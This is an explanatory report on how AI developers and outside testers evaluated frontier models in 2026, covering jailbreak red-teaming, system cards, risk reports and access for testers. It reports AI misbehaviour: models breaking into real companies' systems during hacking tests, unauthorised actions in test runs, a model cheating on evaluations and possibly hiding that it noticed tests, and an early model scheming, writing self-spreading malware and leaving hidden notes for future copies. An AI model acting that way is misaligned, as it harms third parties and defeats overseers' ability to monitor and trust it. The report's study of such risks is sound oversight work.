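The company tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of tasks that involve reproducing known software flaws. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% for the normal model, so the jailbreak barely reduced its performance. With the safeguards on, the jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after repairs.

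The first of these results, from OpenAI, shows that a company cannot count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. Awkward jailbreaks often do, which provides some accidental protection. Cunningham and colleagues found that two earlier jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%.

Four private organisations attacked GPT-5.6 for more than a month, and OpenAI says it dealt with all their findings before launch. UK AISI also tested the model in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. Some allowed long attacks from start to finish. The testers often needed only hours to find a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's skill intact. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each method that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

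Fable 5 may have had far better safeguards than the OpenAI model, but AISI tested the two under different conditions. In the OpenAI test, AISI could see the exact wording of the company's rules, the reasoning of the model that enforced them and the classifiers' verdicts as they happened. No ordinary attacker would have this information. With Fable 5, the testers had little time and had to adapt their methods to long tasks, and AISI warned against comparing that work with its tests of other models. The Decoder reports that AISI also needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5.

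OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public anyway. It argued that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that its other safeguards would still make severe harm difficult. So finding a universal jailbreak does not automatically stop a release. The company has to judge whether attackers will find the next one before its own testers do, and how much damage they could cause before the company fixes it.

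### What a thousand failures prove

Suppose that 1,000 independent attempts to jailbreak a model all fail. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row is (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. (A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of failures.)

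Even a low success rate can produce many successes when a model has a large audience. At a rate of 0.3%, ten million attempts would produce 30,000 successes. On the same assumptions, the 2,000 failures in Fable 5's private reward programme would still be consistent with up to about 15,000 successes in ten million attempts. The public programme's two successes in 100,000 attempts would be consistent with up to roughly 630.

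These calculations assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Red-teaming attempts do not meet these assumptions, because one person may spend a week on a hundred variations of one idea. If the idea is hopeless, all hundred fail, and the testers have learned much less than they would have from a hundred independent attempts.

Real attackers violate the assumption more seriously, since they learn from each failure and share what works. Anthropic reported that the US and British government testers, in earlier work on its safeguards, built a system that started from a weak jailbreak and improved it step by step until it was universal. Because each attempt built on the last, the success rate of the early attempts was of little use in predicting that of the later ones.

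One person can discover a jailbreak and share it, leading to thousands of successful attacks. If each attempt had a one in ten million chance of discovering a universal jailbreak, a test with 100,000 attempts would have only about a 1% chance of finding one. Ten million attempts by the public would have about a 63% chance, and anyone who read about the jailbreak could then use it until the company repaired the safeguards. The safeguards would look excellent for a long time before a burst of successful attacks.

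Some differences between red-teaming and real attacks favour the company. A real attacker risks losing an account after repeated blocks and rarely gets the feedback that red-teamers do. In the 2025 study, Anthropic told participants which of their answers had passed, while a novice might not know whether an answer about weapons was correct. But the company can only ban an attacker if it notices the attack, so the monitoring and the 30 days of stored data matter as much as the number of failed attempts before launch.

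### Grading, repairing and retesting

When staff receive a report of a jailbreak, they first reproduce it and judge how serious it is. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the company then fixes the weakness and adds the jailbreak to its regular tests, so that a later change cannot make it work again unnoticed.

After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for the seriousness of hacking jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

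- **Capability gain.** How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond tools that are already available?
- **Breadth.** On how many kinds of target or task does it work?
- **Ease of weaponisation.** How much work does it take to turn the method into an attack?
- **Discoverability.** How easily can an attacker find or obtain the method?

Staff add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0 whatever its other scores. For the most serious cases, Anthropic promises to start work on a temporary fix as soon as it confirms the severity.

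Anthropic's new classifier blocks the method that led to Fable 5's withdrawal in more than 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. The US government's testing body, CAISI, tried both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Outside testers cannot always retest a fix in time. OpenAI made several updates after AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, and AISI could not verify the final version.

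The draft scale measures capability gain against what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but one that does so today scores zero because every security scanner detects it. This is sensible for old flaws, but the comparison also includes other companies' AI models. A jailbreak's score can therefore fall without any repair if a rival releases a model that does the same thing without a jailbreak.

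## System cards and risk reports

The public learns about a developer's tests and safeguards mostly from documents the developer writes. A system card covers one model and usually comes out on launch day. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, in which it estimates the overall risk from its models as a group and argues for that estimate.

### A system card part by part

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 with a joint system card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invited organisations doing security or biomedical work to apply for Mythos, the less restricted version.

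**Training.** The card starts with how Anthropic made the model, and Mowshowitz found this part essentially unchanged from earlier cards. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic did not disclose Mythos 5's size, architecture, or training data and methods, so readers can check almost nothing in this part.

**Catastrophic risks.** Anthropic then compares the model with the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its evidence on biology includes two planning exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Anthropic also describes the model's weaknesses, such as citing studies only loosely related to the problem and overrating the novelty of small changes to existing work. A biologist with access to Mythos could look for the same weaknesses, but nobody outside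 Anthropic can check its decision on novel weapons because it gives no pass mark for them.

METR tested an early version of the model that was better at automated AI research than the released one, so its results should, if anything, overstate the released model's ability. However, Anthropic already had a newer internal model, and METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up the company's research referred to that one. Someone who reads only the system card learns about the released model but not about Anthropic's best one.

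Anthropic's test of how many known software flaws the model could find is fairly easy to check in principle, because the flaws are public. Its other evidence varies in how easy it is to check. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, who said the model roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in searches for flaws in Firefox. Anthropic also cited an unnamed security firm, which found that one in six of the model's confirmed bugs had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried.

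The company said at launch that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 and that its safeguards were just as robust. Customers will soon notice whether the model refuses less, but checking whether the safeguards are equally strong takes red-teaming that few outsiders can do.

**Alignment.** One test checked whether the model would upload harmful material to public package registries, where programmers download shared code. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, based on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, outside tests and studies of the model's internal activity. Of these, only the outside tests can also have a published account from someone other than Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model before release, and readers could compare the institute's results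 on sandbox escapes with Anthropic's.

The card also includes a model welfare assessment, which considers whether the model might have interests that matter morally. Mowshowitz found few surprises in it.

He complains that the threshold decisions are ultimately "a function of vibes", though he thinks most of them are good. His description is unkind but close to accurate, because the card gives many precise numbers and then a judgement that does not follow from them by any stated rule.

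### What a Risk Report must contain

A Risk Report is supposed to make that judgement in the open. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must publish one every three to six months, covering all its public models and certain internal ones as of a date no more than 30 days earlier. Each report has to include:

- the threats that Anthropic considers, and how it chose them
- the evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour
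- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- the risk that remains after those safeguards, for each threat and overall
- whether the benefits justify that risk, and why
- what has changed since the last report, including any goals that Anthropic missed

Once Anthropic has described a safeguard in a risk report, it must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy departures from it. Describing a safeguard in a system card does not create this duty. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between risk reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, and it can do so in the system card.

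Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, makes eight claims in its case on misalignment, which means that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Others are that the known forms of misalignment should do little harm, that the models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment across most situations, and that Anthropic would probably catch most of the remaining problems before they became catastrophic.

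For the claim about severe hidden misalignment, Anthropic gives four supporting arguments:

1. Earlier models did not turn out to have it.
2. Experiments with training processes designed to go wrong suggest that it is somewhat unlikely.
3. The particular training that these models received was somewhat unlikely to produce it.
4. The alignment tests make it unlikely.

No single argument is strong enough to justify "very unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. That is reasonable if they can fail independently, but the first and fourth both rely on Anthropic being able to recognise a misaligned model. A model that behaves well only in tests would undermine both. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

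It also had Claude review the assessment. This may help find gaps in the reasoning, but it is poor evidence that Claude is trustworthy, since a misaligned Claude would have a strong reason to approve it.

### Redactions and the rule on outside review

Anthropic's policy lets it remove material from the public version for reasons that include complying with the law, protecting its intellectual property, keeping dangerous information from people who could exploit it, and protecting someone's privacy. Since July 2026 Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction, usually with a brief justification. It had already disclosed redactions in its first Risk Report, in February, where the table of contents has an entry for an appendix whose title and text are missing.

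A full outside review is compulsory only when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A highly capable model is one past the automated research threshold, and only Anthropic decides whether a model qualifies. A report is significantly redacted if someone with only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding.

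The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. A compulsory review is not certain, even after Anthropic's November announcement about the research threshold, because the rule refers to a particular model that passes the threshold and Anthropic has not publicly named one.

If a review is compulsory, the Trust must approve the reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships there. They see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. They assess the evidence, the reasoning and the redactions, and can publish criticism as long as they reveal nothing confidential.

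The Trust can also request a review in other cases. Mowshowitz says it did not do so for the August report and thinks it should next time. Separately, Anthropic promises that a third party will check about once a year whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This check does not cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right.

### What the reports and reviews concluded

Anthropic piloted a risk report in October 2025, before the rules existed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the danger that the company's models might take harmful actions on their own. Anthropic published it with an internal review and a review by METR, which has reviewed parts of every Risk Report since.

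| Report and subject | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026, automated research | Low risk | The report did not adequately support this |
| August 2026, misalignment | Low risk, up from very low | The risk was low, but the method was questionable |
| August 2026, automated research | Low risk | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed the threshold |

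METR has mostly agreed with Anthropic about the level of risk but disagreed about how well the company had shown it. This disagreement is useful because the argument in each report is supposed to work for later, more dangerous models too, and a weak argument that leads to a correct conclusion now will eventually lead to a wrong one.

The reviews also led to changes in the text. METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the February 11 version of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised copy it saw on March 3. It published both reviews and expected the public report to change to match the revision (METR, 2026). It did the same with the automated research section of the first Risk Report (METR, 2026). According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR also reused evidence from its sabotage review when it reviewed that section, including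 five passages missing from the public sabotage report, a draft of an internal review of that report, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR worked under different terms each time. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the review, but did neither. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says the review questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low. For the automated research section, METR had much more internal data. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose any removals and whether the missing material mattered to its findings.

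The two August reviews came out nearly ten and nearly twelve weeks after the report. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, and it released Mythos 5.2 four days after the second review. Under the compulsory procedure, Anthropic would ask reviewers to publish within 30 days of receiving the report, which would help a good deal.

The August report also corrected the February one. Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for known chemical and biological weapons changed after Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The Next Web reported the gap under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The danger was probably modest, because contractors are easier to identify than members of the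 public. But Anthropic had published a risk rating while mistakenly believing that its filters were running everywhere they should have been.

The Next Web also describes a change in the novel weapons threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons, and since May it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new wording may well describe the threat better, but someone who compares only the conclusions of successive reports would miss that the threshold had changed.

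The August report does not give the public the details of one incident, though The Next Web reports that Claude read about it during its review.

### Late and missing reports

In 2025, three leading developers launched important models without a report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March, calling it experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it would not write a system card because the model was not at the frontier. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a model card about six weeks later.

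Google and OpenAI had both promised the White House such reports in 2023. Their explanations show how easily a company can get around the promise, because it decides for itself whether a launch counts as a release and whether a model counts as frontier, while customers use the model either way.

Anthropic and OpenAI were more dependable in 2026, when laws in some places had also begun to require publication. Anthropic published cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.2 on their launch days. In April it even published one for Claude Mythos Preview, which it was withholding from the public because of the model's hacking ability. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls it the first model since GPT-2 that a developer had initially held back from the public altogether. OpenAI published substantial cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The more pressing problem with these two companies is now what their reports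 leave out.

Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure disclosure more broadly in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company on 100 aspects of transparency, from how it builds a model to how people use it. The first edition, in 2023, covered ten companies, and the highest scores ranged from 47 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

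*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), published in December, covered thirteen companies and found that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI says xAI and Midjourney disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce those risks. The decline is probably real but hard to measure exactly, because the researchers changed some criteria and added companies they had not scored before.

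Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers transparency reports for 13 companies. Seven of them, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted their own reports for scoring. The researchers wrote the other six, including Anthropic's, from public information. Companies that take part can disclose extra facts in doing so, so comparing the two groups is not quite fair.

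The scores also measure disclosure rather than safety. A company gets credit for describing its tests even if they are weak. IBM's models are also far less dangerous than the ones that concern Anthropic and OpenAI. The 2025 edition scored models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, so it can't be used to judge the much longer reports of 2026.

### Writing the report after deciding to ship

The main objection to system cards is that the company writes its own report and publishes it after deciding to release the model. Outsiders first see the evidence when customers can already use the model. Staff who find a problem late have to describe it in a document whose launch date executives have already set, and everyone involved knows the company needs the report to support the release.

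David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the card for GPT-6 Astra, and resigned in the autumn of 2026. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, he said that the companies "aren't being nearly careful enough" and that the remedy had to go deeper than particular rules or laws and change their culture. Mowshowitz thinks a careful reading of the Astra card shows that things were badly wrong. If he is right, a card can disclose serious problems without affecting the launch.

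The best reply is that published claims can be checked and corrected, while private ones usually cannot. Companies often correct their cards within days. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that had actually come from Claude Opus 4.6, and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match that group's latest report. Two days after the Fable 5 launch, Anthropic fixed errors including mislabelled charts and a wrongly described result.

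Those errors were small, but OpenAI made more substantial changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publication, it added an explanation of which alignment tests it had built after training. This matters because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere. OpenAI also clarified how training related to its honeypot test, which gives a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. It added that finding no failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

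More serious errors took longer to find. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, but the search had left out some transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give METR, staff found the missing transcripts and a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The fourth incident had happened in January, with an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

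Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and published a report on its sabotage risks in February, after the incident but about six months before anyone at the company knew of it. After learning of it, the company searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found no further cases as serious. The episode supports outside review, since Anthropic found the fourth incident only because it was preparing evidence for someone else. It gives less support to publication alone, because readers of the Opus 4.6 reports could not have spotted an incident that Anthropic did not know about.

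None of these corrections stopped or reversed a release. Test results have changed decisions, as when Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and OpenAI paused work on Astra, but both companies acted before publishing the card. Staff may test more carefully because they know they will have to publish, though outsiders cannot observe that effect.

A company could answer much of the objection by letting outsiders examine its evidence before it decides. Anthropic says in its policy that it will try to work towards finishing outside reviews of Risk Reports before the board and the Trust consider them, and that it may require this later. The policy sets no date and contains no similar commitment for system cards.

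## Outside testers and their access before release

A developer writes its own system card, so outside testers are the only other source of evidence about an unreleased model. Two government institutes, several non-profits and a growing number of private firms do this testing. They depend on the developer for access, and none of them can block a release.

### Who tests and on what terms

UK AISI tests AI models for abilities that threaten national security or public safety, and for weaknesses in their safeguards. It had evaluated more than 30 models by the time it published *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers take part voluntarily and often give it far more access than customers get. In July 2026, for example, AISI ran hacking tests on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the companies' classifiers switched off, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's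 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI publishes some of its results, but it shared most of the early ones only with the British government and the companies.

The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in 2025 and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to assess national security risks in American and foreign models, according to Capacity's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI does not always tell the public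 its findings directly. For example, Anthropic disclosed CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards.

METR, the non-profit that reviews Anthropic's Risk Reports, mainly tests whether models can complete long tasks alone and speed up AI research. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on models since March 2023, 12 of which METR wrote in partnership with the developer. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models with open weights, which METR could test without needing permission. When a model stays on a company's servers, an uninvited tester has to wait for the release and then has only the access that customers have.

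An invited tester can see much more. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI provided all of this through its API and kept the weights. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says their review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

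METR's Lucas Sato listed some of what this kind of review had removed from the report on an earlier evaluation for OpenAI, including details of an assurance checklist and longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato said none of the cuts affected the conclusions. That is probably true, but another researcher would need the longer extracts to check METR's interpretation of them.

Apollo Research, another safety group, also had early access to GPT-5.6. It tests for deception and for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo found Sol far less likely than GPT-5.5 to state that it was being tested. Sol may have noticed the tests less often, or it may have noticed them without saying so. METR had been somewhat reassured by Sol's cheating, reasoning that a company able to catch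 such open misbehaviour would probably catch worse. Apollo's finding weakens that inference, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

Private firms mostly do narrower jobs. Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs attacked safeguards before Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic reported their results in its system card. Frontier Design tested Claude Opus 5.5 alongside METR, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

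### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days, where testers of GPT-4 had had months. The figures for 2026 are mixed:

| Model | Tester | Time before release | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | UK AISI | Just over two days | The final safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | Trajectory Labs | At least ten days | Mostly an older model with similar safeguards |
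| GPT-5.6 | Four private organisations | More than a month | Safeguards that OpenAI was still repairing |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | Ten business days | The model, through the API |

Outside testers who start early usually get an unfinished model or a substitute, while those who wait for the final version may have only days to test it. Companies could avoid this by giving testers a month with the finished model before release, but they would lose a month of sales.

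Ten business days is enough to run many tests, because models work fast, but it may not be enough to interpret the results. METR tried to estimate how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a human expert would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based this partly on the general trend in AI and partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer.

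More time would not let outside testers answer every question. METR wants to know whether training makes models behave better or only makes them better at evading OpenAI's monitoring, and it says no ordinary test before release can answer this. A tester would need to see inside the company's systems.

### Advice without a veto

Developers most often respond to outside findings by fixing the flaws, as with the jailbreaks that AISI reported in GPT-5.6. AISI's work with developers may also have strengthened safeguards more widely. The UK government says that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40-fold. But AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the companies had their own reasons to improve them.

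Cases in which a tester delayed a release are harder to find. The closest is from May 2025, when Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4. According to the Bengali news site বং-সময় সংবাদ's *অ্যানথ্রোপিকের এআই গবেষকদের প্রতি ঝুঁকিপূর্ণ কৌশলগুলি প্রদর্শন করে*, Apollo found that the model schemed and deceived more than any other frontier model it had encountered. The model had tried to write self-spreading malware and had left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version, even inside the company. Anthropic launched a later version and said further changes and precautions had made it safe. Apollo's advice was useful, but nobody can tell whether it delayed the release without knowing Anthropic's original schedule.

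Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both released even though AISI had at least partly bypassed their safeguards. Neither company broke an agreement, because the testers only had the right to advise.

A company can also use a test to support a claim that the tester did not set out to check. METR (2026) wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 "was not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic said in the system card that the model fell short of its automated research threshold and that external testing "produced findings consistent with this determination". Both statements can be accurate, but a hurried reader would probably think that an outsider had confirmed the decision. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before publishing it in the card, although METR wrote the first draft and approved the final text.

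### The September 2026 request

Governments can also restrict a tester's access. In early September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations. It was also working with the US government to widen access gradually, according to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ*.

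AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that AISI still had early access to some of the world's most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

On September 22 Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Politico also reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

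A senior US official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners saw the models. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the official as saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This claim is hard to reconcile with the surprise in Britain, but AISI's early tests of Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra would be consistent with it if US agencies had seen those models first.

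Anthropic appears to have complied. Kelly describes Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that the company had not submitted to AISI, and Anthropic's launch announcement named only METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. What OpenAI did with Sol and Luna is less clear, and the company declined to comment.

The security argument has some merit, because a model that finds software flaws is most dangerous before defenders have fixed them, and every extra organisation with early access is another possible source of leaks. But AISI was an experienced tester working for a close ally, and with so little time before a launch, going second can mean not testing at all. The two governments could have tested at the same time.

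British officials publicly played down the effect and stressed that the two countries were working closely together, while the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, privately lobbied Washington to reverse the policy. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that he had succeeded, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment, but Narayan confirmed the change in a speech that Monday. He was cautious about how long it would last, saying that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

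AISI had regained access by November, at least with Anthropic, since it tested Mythos 5.2 before the model's release on November 9. No one has described any legal force behind the US request, but it cut off access for about a month for AISI, which Bloomberg calls the world's best-funded government AI tester.

### Independence and what it would cost

Financial independence is easier for outside testers to secure than other kinds of independence. The British government allotted AISI £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Reporter.gr. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI give it free use of their models, which it uses partly for its own research and engineering. A commercial firm that hopes for another contract has a stronger reason to please the developer.

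Control over access is a bigger problem, because the companies choose who evaluates them and can choose someone else next time. They also have a say in what those evaluators publish. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over this, for fear of leaking trade secrets. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that this is difficult to settle because the information a company most wants to protect can be the same information a reviewer needs to judge the risk.

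Anthropic's answer, announced on October 15, is a system with three tiers:

- **Narrow reviews.** The evaluator investigates a limited topic and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level.
- **Wider reviews.** The evaluator gets more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly.
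- **Embedded reviews.** The evaluator has similar publication rights and roughly the access of an employee. Six METR researchers work this way, with company computers and office space.

Even the embedded researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. The lack of architectural detail is a serious gap, because architecture affects how much a model can reason without writing anything down, and so how well anyone can monitor it.

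Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic's lowest tier does not let evaluators publish without prior restrictions. The company has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the current review.

METR had deep access for its study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That is far longer than any test in the table above, but Anthropic redacted the study so heavily that readers could not check much of it. Anthropic had agreed to the study before it set up the embedded team, so these redactions are not a fair test of the new rules, which limit redactions to narrow categories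 defined in advance.

The company compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that big banks get whole teams and decades of established procedure, while six people at an AI company will struggle just to keep up with the reading. The two arrangements also differ in authority, since a bank does not pick its examiners.

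METR has proposed that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, publish assessments promptly and disclose every limit on access. It also wants to examine whether a company's internal AI agents could get away with serious harm, which requires continuous work inside the company instead of a short test before each launch. Company staff would have to spend time on this, secrets would be more likely to leak, and evaluators would need many more people with rare skills. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks apart, so a month of outside testing for each would keep a team busy for most of that time.

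Giving testers access to models without safeguards creates risks. In AISI's July tests, which included the Mythos 5 incident, models took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs. AISI shut the tests down within about an hour of a security alert and found no lasting harm. It has since stopped connecting such tests to the internet by default and is adding real-time monitoring and tighter network controls.

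## Limited release, delay and internal use

A company with doubts about a model has several choices besides releasing it to everyone or keeping it secret. It can give the model to a few partners, offer verified users more than the public gets, sell everyone a weaker version, or wait. Anthropic did all four with its Mythos models in 2026.

### What each choice protects against

| Choice | Who can use the model | What it protects against | Who bears the cost |
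|---|---|---|---|
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | Attackers getting the model before defenders have fixed the flaws it can find | Everyone left out, and the developer, which loses sales |
| Tiers of verified users | Everyone, with looser filters for people who prove who they are | Anonymous misuse | Honest researchers who can't prove their credentials |
| Weaker public version | Everyone, behind strict filters | Misuse, for as long as the filters hold | Ordinary users whose harmless requests the filters block |
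| Delay | Nobody outside the company | Launching before the safeguards work | Customers, and a developer whose rivals keep releasing models |

Limiting a model's release, delaying it or keeping the model internal does not prevent theft of the weights or restrain a model that misbehaves while the company's own staff are using it. A delay can even increase the risk of internal misbehavior if staff use the model in the meantime. The protection is also temporary, because a rival may release a similar model.

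### Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Through *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and its rival Google, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It wanted them to find and repair flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

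One of the flaws, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The maintainers of both programs have patched them.

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, according to Anthropic's May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Checking the flaws, reporting them and writing patches by then took longer than finding them. The value of a head start for defenders therefore depends on how many flaws they repair during it, and a long list of unrepaired flaws is itself a target for theft.

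Anthropic bore part of the burden of limiting access to Mythos, offering up to $100 million in usage credits and giving $4 million to open-source security groups. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a larger sacrifice in October, writing that Anthropic held the model back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical Tech Trenches blog post. Limited access also put organisations outside the programme at a disadvantage. A small software firm, for example, could not check its own code with the model but would face the same attackers once similar models spread.

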